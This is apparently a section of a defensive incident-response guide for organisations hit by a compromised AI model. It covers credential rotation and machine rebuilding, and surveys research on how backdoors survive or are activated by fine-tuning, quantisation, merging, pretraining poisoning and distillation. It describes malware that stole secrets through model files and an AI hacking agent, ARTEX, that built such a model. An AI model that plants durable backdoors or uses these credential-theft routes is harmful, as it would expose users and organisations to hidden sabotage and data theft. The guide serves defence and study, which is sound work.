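Some organisations cannot stop a model immediately without hurting people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest cutting off everyone except a short list of essential users. This works well against misuse by outsiders but helps much less when the fault is in the model. In one of the paper's scenarios, the essential users keep receiving wrong answers after the cutoff.

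Isolation has a similar limit. It confines a credential stealer, but a backdoored model can still give a harmful answer that someone may act on. Continued use is therefore easiest to defend if a wrong answer would do little harm or a qualified person independently checks every answer. The model should have no tools, and its output should not go into other systems or training data. The exception should also have an end date, or it may become permanent.

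A hospital that uses a model to sort incoming letters might meet these conditions for a few days, if staff read every letter anyway. An agent that sends payments would not, because it needs the access that isolation removes. The firm's product doesn't qualify because it has to exchange messages with customers over a network, and those customers can manage without it. The firm keeps one copy of the intruder's revision running on an isolated machine, only for its investigators.

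## Replacing exposed credentials and rebuilding machines

The example firm has stopped the model, but the attacker still has every password and key that the stealer sent out. The firm must identify which secrets the stealer could read, invalidate each one, and rebuild the machines where the stealer ran.

### What a loading process can read

A program that loads a model has the permissions of the person or service that started it. Malicious code in the model's files gets the same permissions, so it can read secrets that have nothing to do with the model.

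On a server, the easiest secrets to steal are often in environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. Developers commonly store database passwords and API keys in them. On Linux, a process can often use the `/proc` folder to read the variables of other processes running under the same account.

Cloud servers usually also have a metadata service, an internal address that gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for the provider's other services. Google Cloud says its command-line tool finds these credentials automatically when it runs on one of the company's machines. Malware can request them the same way, without first finding a password.

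Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and by default it gives each pod a token for the cluster's control interface. *Kubernetes service account tokens* points out that this happens even if the pod never uses the token, and that any process in the pod can read it from disk.

A developer's laptop may also hold SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and passwords saved in the browser. Hugging Face's software normally saves the user's hub token in the folder that contains the model cache. If that token allows uploads, a thief can publish files under the company's name.

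Microsoft (2026) describes a March 2026 campaign that reached LiteLLM, a library that AI applications use to call models. The malware searched for Amazon, Google and Azure credentials, Kubernetes secrets and database passwords. One exposed process can lead to a wide intrusion. According to Elastic, the intruder in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran code in a data-processing worker, stole credentials and moved on to several clusters.

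### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that impersonated it. The model page copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added instructions to run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS (The Hacker News, 2026).

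The second script, `loader.py`, first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loader. A function named as if it verified a checksum then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The attackers could change that command at any time without touching the repository, so a saved copy of the repository does not show what a given machine received. On Linux and macOS, this step failed without an error message.

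On Windows, the command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights and set Microsoft Defender to ignore the next program. The script then started that program through a scheduled task with a name similar to that of the Edge browser's updater, and deleted the task two seconds later.

The program was a credential stealer that took browser passwords and cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, login details for file servers, and screenshots of every monitor. It also checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, where researchers often test malware, so a test there might have shown nothing suspicious.

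The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two formats that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of the real downloads would have gone to people who used Linux or a Mac, or who never ran the scripts. A company should not treat a high count as evidence that a model is safe.

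HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran a file from the repository on Windows to isolate the machine and reimage it (erase the disk and install a clean system) before logging in to anything from it. These users should also treat their browser sessions as stolen, even for accounts whose passwords the browser never saved. After a login, a website gives the browser a session cookie that keeps the user logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can often enter the account without the password or the second login factor.

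### Models that sent secrets out through the hub

The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 ran its code when someone loaded it with `trust_remote_code` turned on, so victims did not need to run a separate script. According to ThreatRoundup's account of JFrog's findings, the code read the environment variables of its own process and of the container's first process, along with any Kubernetes token. It also collected details of the running programs, disks, network and graphics processors.

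The attacker hid the same code in two pickle files and added an attack to the chat template. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickle files by default. Transformers blocks the template attack by running templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment, but some model servers run them without one. Two machines that load the same model could therefore face different risks, so investigators need to record each machine's software versions and settings.

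This stealer uploaded the stolen data as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token in its code, whereas many stealers send data to a server the attacker runs. A company that watches only for connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably miss the upload, since its model servers contact Hugging Face anyway. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads, which again requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic.

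The code first stole data from the attacker's own machine. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking, had created and uploaded the model while running on GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on itself, which put its OpenAI key, database password and task list on the internet, where JFrog's researchers could read them. A victim of this method should therefore not assume that only one attacker has its secrets.

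Five hours later, the same account published another fake model under a new username. The model contained no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. It looked for model folders, the Hugging Face cache and the settings of three data services, which suggested that the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving platform. JFrog found no data from a real victim of either model.

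### Which machines ran the code

An organisation can usually leave a machine's credentials alone if it has good evidence that nobody loaded the model there.

The best evidence that someone loaded the model is a log of program starts or a model server's own log. The Transformers library copies a publisher's Python files into a separate `modules` folder before running them. If the intruder's file is there, somebody almost certainly loaded the model with custom code allowed.

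Some malware leaves traces. JFrog's list for the fake Llama model includes temporary files whose names begin with `.exec-` or `.loot-`. The Privacy Filter malware removed its scheduled task, but could leave a command window open with `update.bat` in its command line. Finding such a trace confirms that the malware ran, but finding none doesn't rule it out, since a restart may clear temporary files and a container's files usually disappear with the container.

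In the example, nine of the 14 machines with the bad revision in their caches loaded it. The other five have complete logs with no sign of a load. The two container images ran only on servers among the nine, and the internal store and the backup held the files without loading them. The firm also finds no machine outside the nine that loaded a derivative containing the altered Python file.

### Why isolation comes before rotation

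As long as the stealer can run, it can collect new secrets as well as old ones.

Something similar may have happened to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Its maintainers disclosed a break-in on 1 March 2026 and began replacing their credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that they did not revoke all the old ones at the same time and that the work took a few days. An attacker with one token that still worked could have used it to read the new credentials. Snyk quotes the Trivy team's admission that attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

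On 19 March, an attacker used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a related GitHub tool to credential-stealing malware. The slow rotation plausibly made this possible, though nobody has proved it. The campaign reached LiteLLM on 24 March.

People's accounts have the same problem. Google Cloud warns that an attacker with lasting access to a workstation may copy a user's tokens again after the user logs back in. Forcing a logout therefore achieves very little while the workstation is still infected.

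The firm disconnects all nine machines before it changes anything. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would not be enough, because malware could upload data to the hub, as the fake Llama model did. The firm must also cut the machines' connections to internal services that issue credentials.

### Listing secrets by reach

The firm probably cannot tell exactly what the stealer took, so it lists everything the stealer could have read. OSV's notice on Trivy likewise treats every secret that an affected pipeline could reach as exposed. GitGuardian's *Trivy's March Supply Chain Attack Shows Where Secret Exposure Hurts Most* suggests also asking which secrets are still active, what each one unlocks, and which ones the team must replace first to stop the attacker from going further. GitGuardian sells tools for managing secrets, but the advice does not depend on them.

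Each of the firm's nine machines could read its own SSH key, hub token and cloud account key file. Each could also read three secrets that all nine share: the database password, the email service key and a token for the internal store.

| | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Times a machine could read a secret | 9 × (3 + 3) | 54 |
| Different secrets to replace | (9 × 3) + 3 | 30 |

The shared secrets deserve attention first because the stealer needs to work on only one machine to get them. If it had a 20% chance of working on each of the nine machines, independently of the others, an SSH key stored on one machine would have a 20% chance of being stolen, while a password shared by all nine would have an 87% chance. The stealer will tend to succeed or fail on similar machines together, so the true figure for the shared password is probably lower, but it cannot be below 20%.

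The firm first replaces the upload token for the internal store. An attacker who still had that token could replace the clean models the firm needs for recovery. The firm then replaces the database password because it gives access to customers' messages.

A stolen secret may also unlock others. If one of the cloud keys could open a password vault with 50 more secrets, the firm would have 80 to replace. The firm checks the permissions of all 30 secrets and finds no such access. It also checks whether anyone changed a secret during the past 40 days, since the stealer could have read the new value the next time the model loaded.

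If one of the five machines that only downloaded the model had no logs, the firm could treat it as a tenth infected machine. This would add only three secrets to the list, because it is replacing the shared ones anyway. The firm would also have to rebuild the machine, but that may well cost less than a long investigation.

### Tokens that outlive a key change

Programs often use a long-lived key to get access tokens, which are temporary credentials for other services. Replacing the key stops an attacker from getting more tokens with it, but tokens the attacker already has may still work.

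According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), an application that receives an access token from Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, checks the token's digital signature and reads its expiry time and permissions from the token itself. It normally does not ask Entra whether the account is still active. An attacker can therefore keep using an existing access token until it expires, even after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, which programs use to get new access tokens. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives the same warning in *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025).

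The main exception is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies participating applications of events such as a disabled account. Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours under this system because it relies on those events to end access early. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August 2026 post about using continuous access evaluation for service principals, the accounts that programs use. This matters for model servers because they usually log in with such accounts.

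On Google Cloud, nobody can revoke an access token issued to a service account, which is an account used by software. To block a stolen token, an administrator has to disable the account, delete it or apply a policy that denies it access. Google tells administrators who disable an account to wait at least 60 minutes before turning it back on, because a stolen token could otherwise start working again. The wait can be up to 12 hours if the organisation has allowed tokens that last longer.

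According to *Permissions for temporary security credentials* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, nobody can revoke these credentials before they expire, but AWS checks their permissions at every request. An administrator can therefore remove the permissions, leaving the attacker with a valid but useless credential. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says the credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours and that a permissions change may take a few minutes to work.

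Programs on AWS commonly use a role, a set of permissions that they take on for a limited session. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks every session of a role that began before the administrator pressed it, or up to about 30 seconds afterward to allow for delays. Later sessions work normally, so malware on a machine that is still connected could use the next one. The block also doesn't affect requests signed with a user's long-term key, which the firm has to replace separately.

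| Temporary credential | Usual lifetime | How to end access sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud service account token | 60 minutes, or up to 12 hours by policy | Disable or delete the account, or deny its permissions |
| AWS role session | One hour by default, up to 12 hours | Block all sessions older than a chosen time |
| Microsoft Entra access token | One hour by default, up to 28 hours with continuous access evaluation | Disable the account and revoke its sessions, if the application supports continuous access evaluation |
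| Kubernetes pod token | Limited, and set by the cluster | Delete the pod |
| Browser session cookie | Set by each website | End all sessions on that website |

The one-hour default for AWS roles comes from a post on AWS's security blog. AWS's *Revoke user access* gives a procedure for companies whose staff reach AWS through its single sign-on service. The procedure depends on a blocking policy that the company has set up in advance, so an administrator who first reads it during an incident will lose time.

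In Kubernetes, deleting a pod cancels the token that the cluster gave it, so investigators should first copy any evidence they need from the pod. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* notes that administrators can also create tokens that never expire, and that versions before 1.22 created long-term tokens automatically. The firm has to search for these tokens and delete the secret that stores each one.

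Browser cookies take more work to revoke because each website controls its own. Microsoft says that Entra cannot directly revoke a session that another application issued, even if the user logged in to it through Entra. For every laptop among the nine, the firm therefore lists the websites its owner used and ends the sessions on each.

### Issuing the new secrets

An administrator should create the new secrets on a machine that never loaded the model, using an account whose credentials were not on an infected machine. If the only administrator works on an infected laptop, they first need a clean machine and a new login.

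Google usually advises creating a new credential, giving it to every program that needs it, and only then revoking the old one. This avoids an outage, but the stolen credential works in the meantime. When an organisation knows that an attacker probably has a secret, it should generally revoke it first and accept a short interruption. The firm has already turned off automatic drafting, so it can revoke most of the 30 secrets immediately with little disruption. Other products also use the database, so the firm schedules a ten-minute interruption the same afternoon to replace the database password.

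Google also suggests disabling an old service account key before deleting it. If a forgotten program stops working, the team can see what depended on the key. Ideally, the team then gives that program the new key and leaves the old one disabled.

While replacing its secrets, the firm could also stop sharing them between machines. If each of the nine machines had its own six secrets, including a database password, email key and store token, the firm would have 54 to manage, but a stealer on one machine would expose only that machine's six. The firm could also remove secrets that a machine does not need. A server that only runs a model rarely needs a hub token that allows uploads, and many pods can do without a Kubernetes token.

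### Looking for use of the old secrets

The firm then searches its logs for signs that the attacker used the stolen secrets. For each secret, it searches the period from when a machine that could read the secret first loaded the model until the secret, and every token obtained with it, stopped working.

Google recommends reviewing all of the compromised account's activity in that period, including activity through other accounts. It also recommends checking for new keys and user accounts, because an attacker who created one can use it to get back in after the firm has replaced all 30 original secrets. The firm has to delete any new key or user account it cannot explain.

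Some malware leaves evidence in the victim's online accounts. The Trivy malware's backup method for sending out stolen data created a repository named `tpcp-docs` in the victim's GitHub organisation. According to OSV's notice, that repository is a sign that the theft may have succeeded.

Shared secrets are harder to investigate because nine machines used them legitimately, so one more login may not stand out. Once a secret no longer works, any attempt to use it comes from either the attacker or a program that someone forgot to update, so the firm sets an alert for such attempts.

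The search finds no unfamiliar logins, new keys or new accounts. But the database never recorded who read which messages, so the firm cannot rule out that the attacker read customers' messages. This affects what the firm has to tell its customers. If the logs had shown a login from one of the nine machines to a tenth, the firm would have had to isolate the tenth machine too and add its secrets to the list.

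### Rebuilding the machines

Deleting the Privacy Filter stealer's files may not be enough to clean an infected machine. HiddenLayer found that the stealer did not set itself up to run again after a restart, which is a reasonable argument for only removing the malware. But the attackers could change the command that the loader fetched, so a machine infected on another day may have received something else. One of the servers in that attack had also distributed a program linked to remote-control malware. The stealer ran with full administrator rights, which would have let it turn off the security tools that could find anything left behind.

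For most laptops and servers, reimaging takes a few hours and removes nearly all doubt about whether the machine is still compromised. Immediate reimaging is harder to justify for a machine that controls essential equipment and has no spare, but such a machine should stay isolated until someone can replace it.

Before erasing a disk, the firm checks that it has the evidence it needs. Microsoft notes that a remote wipe works only when the device is connected to the internet. The firm has disconnected its nine machines, so an engineer erases each one by hand.

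The new system must come from a source the attacker could not have changed. The firm uses original installation files and a system image from before the model was first loaded, 40 days ago. Restoring a whole user folder from a recent backup could bring back the model cache or an altered script, so staff restore only the documents and code they need, and someone reviews the code.

For containers, the firm deletes the old pods and builds new images without the compromised model. One of the nine machines normally builds the firm's container images, so every image it has built since it first loaded the model is suspect, including images for products that never used the model. The firm rebuilds all of these images on a clean machine.

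An engineer starts each rebuilt machine on a restricted network and watches its outgoing connections for a day before giving it new secrets. Any malware the engineer missed will find no new secrets during that day.

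## Which derivatives inherit the fault

The firm has to check its six derivatives separately for each of two faults they may have inherited from the intruder's revision. The stealer is code in a file, so an engineer can look for it. A backdoor would be in the weights, so a derivative that passes every scan may still have one.

### Malicious code

Malicious code reaches a derivative only if a person or program copies the file that contains it, and programs often do this automatically. The parent's Python files may end up in a fine-tune's folder, and a GGUF converter usually copies the parent's chat template into the new file.

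An engineer may be able to remove malicious code from a pickle file by loading the file and saving the weights in a format that cannot hold code, such as safetensors. But loading the pickle file can run the code, which could change the weights before the engineer saves them. The engineer should therefore convert the file on an isolated machine with no credentials, and erase the machine afterwards.

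A derivative with no malicious files may still be unsafe if an attacker controlled the machine that made it. A program on a training machine could alter the training data or replace the finished weights. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites an attack in which a compromised quantisation tool plants a backdoor by changing which way it rounds the weights. A credential stealer probably does nothing this elaborate, but the firm should suspect every model made on the nine infected machines since they first loaded the intruder's revision, including models with a different parent.

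### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor

Fine-tuning adjusts the parent's weights to make good answers to the new data more likely. If the firm trains on customer enquiries and none of them contains the trigger, no example trains the model to respond to it differently. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because the same weights affect many answers.

*BadNets* (2017) showed that someone could distribute an image classifier with a hidden backdoor. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted backdoors triggered by rare words in language models, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year, and the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

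Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for the effect of one small training step. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably obeys the trigger. After the step, the loss is approximately:

*L* − *η* × (*b* · *c*)

Here *η* is the size of the step. The gradient *b* describes how a change in each weight would affect the backdoor's loss, and *c* describes how it would affect the loss on the clean training data. The product *b* · *c* is found by multiplying the two gradients' values for each weight and adding up the results. Learning the clean task strengthens the backdoor if this total is positive, weakens it if the total is negative, and barely changes it if the total is near zero.

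The formula cannot predict the result of thousands of steps, but it suggests that a backdoor is more likely to survive if it starts strong and clean training pushes the weights in a compatible direction. The researchers varied the backdoors' initial strength while keeping this compatibility roughly constant. After fine-tuning, the backdoors that started weakest worked 23% of the time, and those that started strongest worked up to 95% of the time.

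### How much survives full fine-tuning

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues put a backdoor into three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A particular comment in code triggered the models to try to upload a file of secrets to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean coding sessions and 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

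They also tested a hardened backdoor, for which the attacker does extra training before publishing the model. This training makes the backdoor stronger and more compatible with ordinary coding practice, and the attacker doesn't need the developer's data. The ordinary backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. The table shows how often each kind worked afterwards:

| Model size | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
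|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a difference of one or two points means little. Fine-tuning greatly weakened the ordinary backdoor, while reinforcement learning barely affected what was left. When the researchers put the trigger as early as possible in the session, however, the ordinary backdoor's success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning.

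More training on the same data reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. Another 3,100 steps on fresh data then reduced it to 2%. The fresh data came from failed coding sessions, so its novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop.

Some backdoors are noticeable because inserting them damages the model. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 34% of the problems in a coding benchmark before the researchers inserted the backdoor and 7% afterwards. But *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by the length of the input, that standard accuracy tests would miss. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news stories, an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned on the same task.

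Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, then on programming and mathematics. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, a simple backdoor's success rate fell from 87% to 2%. When the trigger was chosen so that clean training would reinforce the backdoor, the success rate stayed at 99% or 100% on all three models.

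In the second round of training, Cui and colleagues mixed in examples of the original task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting old skills. When they left these examples out for the largest model, the optimised backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell from 88% to 81%. A company that mixes in such examples to preserve a model's skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

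A backdoor can also enter a model much earlier, during pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put malicious documents into 0.1% of the text used to train new models from scratch, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

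The attack rarely worked before fine-tuning, because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A parent model can therefore pass a test that its fine-tunes would fail.

Some attackers could exploit this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. The attacker simulates fine-tuning in advance without needing to know the user's data, but the attack works much less well if the user's task conflicts with the hidden behaviour. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision encoders, models that turn images into numbers for other software to use.

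### Adapters and merges

A backdoor in a base model remains when the model runs with an adapter. The firm could move the adapter to a clean revision of the same base. An adapter trained on clean data is unlikely to have learned the backdoor, but it was fitted to slightly different weights, so the firm would have to test the combination or retrain the adapter.

An adapter can also be malicious itself. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* presents one that activates when the user quantises the base model. The attacker does not modify the base model or need to know which quantisation method the user will choose.

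Merging often weakens a simple backdoor, because each parent contributes only part of the final weights. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), a simple backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked every time before merging and never afterwards. A backdoor designed for merging still worked more than 90% of the time across three models and four merging methods.

The parent may even seem harmless before the merge. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) built a model that never misbehaved in tests, even with the trigger. Once merged with an ordinary coding model, it complied with 92% to 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and at most 2% of those without it. The result was similar across a wide range of merge settings, so the firm cannot clear a merged model just because the suspect parent contributed a small share.

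### Behaviour that appears only after quantising

Quantising rounds each weight slightly, so an ordinary backdoor may well survive it. Quantising can also activate a backdoor that does nothing at full precision. *AGENTQ* (2026) explains that this is possible because many different weights round to the same value. For example, if a format kept only one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 would both become 0.3.

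An attacker can train a malicious model and work out how far each weight can move and still round to the same value when quantised. The attacker then trains the model to behave normally while keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model passes safety tests, but quantising it gives the same weights as quantising the malicious version.

GGUF formats use more complex rounding, but *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, ICML 2025) showed that this does not prevent the attack. The paper tested three models and nine GGUF formats. Quantising increased the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points in one scenario, planted content by 85.0 points in another, and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points in a third.

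An attacker can plant a fault that appears only after someone modifies the model, without knowing which modification they will use. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave normally as published but maliciously after random changes that imitated quantising, merging or pruning. They tested 156 combinations of four models, three harmful behaviours and 13 modifications. The harmful behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of these combinations, compared with at most 6% before modification. In a preliminary experiment, harmless fine-tuning could also activate it.

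The user's quantisation settings also affect how often the fault appears. Some quantisation methods use sample text to decide how to round the weights. A Llama model inserted the attacker's chosen word into 16% of its answers when quantised with one set of samples, and into 94% with another. A test of one quantised copy is therefore weak evidence about another made with different settings. The firm compared the two revisions at full precision, so its test does not rule out the fault in either of its quantised copies.

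### Distillation and synthetic data

A distilled model, or student, may learn only from text its teacher generates, or also from the teacher's logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers refused at least 99% of such requests. Students trained on the teachers' written answers to ordinary requests refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' logits for the same ordinary requests refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests, even though their training data contained no backdoor examples.

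A rare trigger seldom appears in the text used for distillation, so the student model has little chance to learn what it does. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) tries to solve this by building a trigger from several common words, each of which can appear often even if the full combination is rare. Mansurov and colleagues used a similar trigger and still found almost no transfer through written answers, so the attack seems to depend on details of the setup.

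A model's traits can also pass to a student model through text that seems unrelated to them. Researchers first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that a teacher model that favoured owls generated number sequences, and a student trained on them began to favour owls too. The preference passed on when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed.

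*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor can be passed on this way. The teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate reached 17% before falling to 8.5%. A separate test with letter counting again found no transfer between different base models.

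Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is reliable in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, named after a common way to train adapters. In their experiments on preferences for animals and similar traits, the effect depended on the adapter's size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually faded when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those used in training. Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, and claim only to have shown that such transfer is possible.

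For most companies, a student that shares the suspect model's base or learned from its logits is therefore a bigger concern than an unrelated model trained on a few thousand of its answers. The firm could accidentally create a student with the same base if it fine-tuned the older revision on replies that the intruder's revision had drafted. Filtering out suspicious words might not help, because the number sequences contained nothing suspicious.

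### Whether cleaning works

Researchers disagree about how fully additional training can repair a backdoored model. Some have proposed clean fine-tuning as a simple remedy, and the fall from 100% to between 7% and 20% in the experiment by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues gives them some support. But the hardened backdoors in the same experiment survived much better. How well fine-tuning works depends largely on whether the attacker prepared for it, which the defender usually can't know.

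A small remaining risk may also be too high. If a backdoor still worked 2% of the time, an attacker who sent 50 triggered inputs would have about a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

Several of the more targeted methods require the defender to know the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights so that the model answers as if the trigger were absent, but it assumes the defender knows both the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. This could help after a detailed report from a researcher. However, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) points out that a trigger can now be a sentence structure or a writing style, which is much harder to identify than a strange word.

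*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a defense that first searches for the trigger, then uses it to retrain the model on 512 clean prompts. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. The paper also tests an attacker who tries to hide the trigger's effect on the model's first predictions. Hiding the effect made the attack much less effective, reducing its success from 82% to 6% in one setup. However, masked diffusion models fill in hidden words over several rounds, whereas most language models write one token after another, so the defense may not work as well on the kind of model the firm adopted.

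Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues suggest in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) that when defenders don't know the trigger, they plant their own backdoor and then train the model to ignore it. In tests on three model families, removing one backdoor could also suppress others that the researchers had not targeted. But a defender can't confirm that the method has suppressed an unknown backdoor. *ReQOR* (2026) addresses the same problem for quantised models. It looks for changes that quantising causes inside the model when it processes harmless inputs, and tries to repair them.

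A firm can also try to detect triggered inputs while the model is running. Cui and colleagues tested BadActs, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity, against their optimised backdoor. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of harmless ones. At that rate, a firm that received 1,000 harmless inputs a day would get about 100 false alarms.

Cleaning can replace rebuilding when the fault is outside the weights. If the suspect revision's weights exactly match those of a trusted revision, the organisation can delete the malicious script or replace the template. It can also keep the derivatives if it removes any copied files and trusts the machines that made the derivatives.

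Cleaning the weights is harder to justify, but it may be reasonable if the organisation knows the trigger, can test the repaired model thoroughly and cannot rebuild because it has lost the training data or has no clean parent. It should then use the repaired model only where a bad answer would do little harm. If the trigger is unknown, nobody can tell whether the cleaning worked, so an organisation that can rebuild should do so.

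### The firm's six derivatives

The firm made fine-tune B 70 days ago, according to its training log, 25 days before the reported takeover. B's parent must therefore be the revision that the firm adopted 120 days ago. The intruder could have used the stolen upload token to replace B in the internal store, so the firm compares B's current hash with the one in the training log. The hashes match, which shows that nobody has changed B since training. But as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes, provenance records do not show that a model behaves safely, so B is still no more trustworthy than its parent.

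The firm made A and C from the intruder's revision. The other three derivatives descend from one or the other:

| Derivative | Contains the altered Python file | Weights may contain a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune A | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune B | No | No, if the takeover date is right |
| Fine-tune C | Yes | Yes |
| Merge of A and B | No, because the merging tool copied B's files | Yes, through A |
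| Quantised copy of C | No | Yes, through C |
| Quantised copy of the merge | No | Yes, through A |

A search for the stealer would flag only A and C, but five of the six derivatives are suspect. Deleting the Python file would not clear A or C, because the firm still cannot explain why the intruder changed the weights. The firm has the older revision and its own training data, so it decides to rebuild all five rather than try to clean them.

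The firm can rule out B only because the log has a date for it. If the firm had recorded the repository's name without a date or commit hash, it could not have shown which revision B came from, and all six derivatives would be suspect.

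## Rolling back, rebuilding and checking past output

The example firm now has clean machines and new credentials, but automatic drafting is still off. To turn it back on, the firm has to choose a revision it can trust and rebuild five of its six derivatives. It also has to check what the compromised models produced over the past 40 days.

### How the cause decides the last known good version

An absence of complaints is not enough to make a revision the last known good version, since a backdoor can go unnoticed for as long as nobody uses its trigger. The right choice depends on what went wrong:

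| Cause | Last known good version | What could make it the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone took over the publisher's account | The latest revision from before the takeover | The takeover began earlier than anyone noticed |
| An attacker breached the hub | A copy downloaded before the breach | The breach began earlier than the hub reported |
| Poisoned data got into an honest publisher's training | The latest revision trained without that data | Earlier revisions used some of the same data |
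| The publisher was malicious from the start | None from that publisher | A replacement from someone else may descend from the same model |
| The publisher withdrew a sound model | The revision already in use | The publisher had a reason it did not disclose |

Rolling back to an early revision does not help when the publisher is malicious. For example, the first versions of Mir2k's models had clean templates, but the trojan was already in the files. If a malicious publisher has only repackaged a well-known model, the original maker's weights may still be safe.

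It can be hard to tell when a takeover began, as Linux developers found after the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz. The attacker was one of xz's maintainers, so releases from before the backdoor could also contain the attacker's work. CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) advised users to go back to an uncompromised version such as 5.4.6. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, went back to 5.4.5. In Debian's *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, a developer called this an emergency stopgap, because nobody yet knew whether the attacker had also tampered with earlier releases. Gentoo, another distribution, had gone back to 5.4.2.

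Debian labelled its rollback `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1` so that update software would treat the old code as newer than the backdoored 5.6.1 and install it. Debian kept the old code for 79 days before moving to 5.6.2. A company whose scripts always fetch the newest model needs a similar measure, such as publishing the old revision in its internal store as a new release.

The firm in the example phones the publisher. The first login the publisher doesn't recognize was 45 days ago, which agrees with the report, but an intruder might have altered the login records. Commit dates are also weak evidence, because whoever makes a Git commit can choose its date. The publisher also has a copy of the original weights on a disk that was offline throughout, and the copy's hashes match those of the revision the firm adopted 120 days ago.

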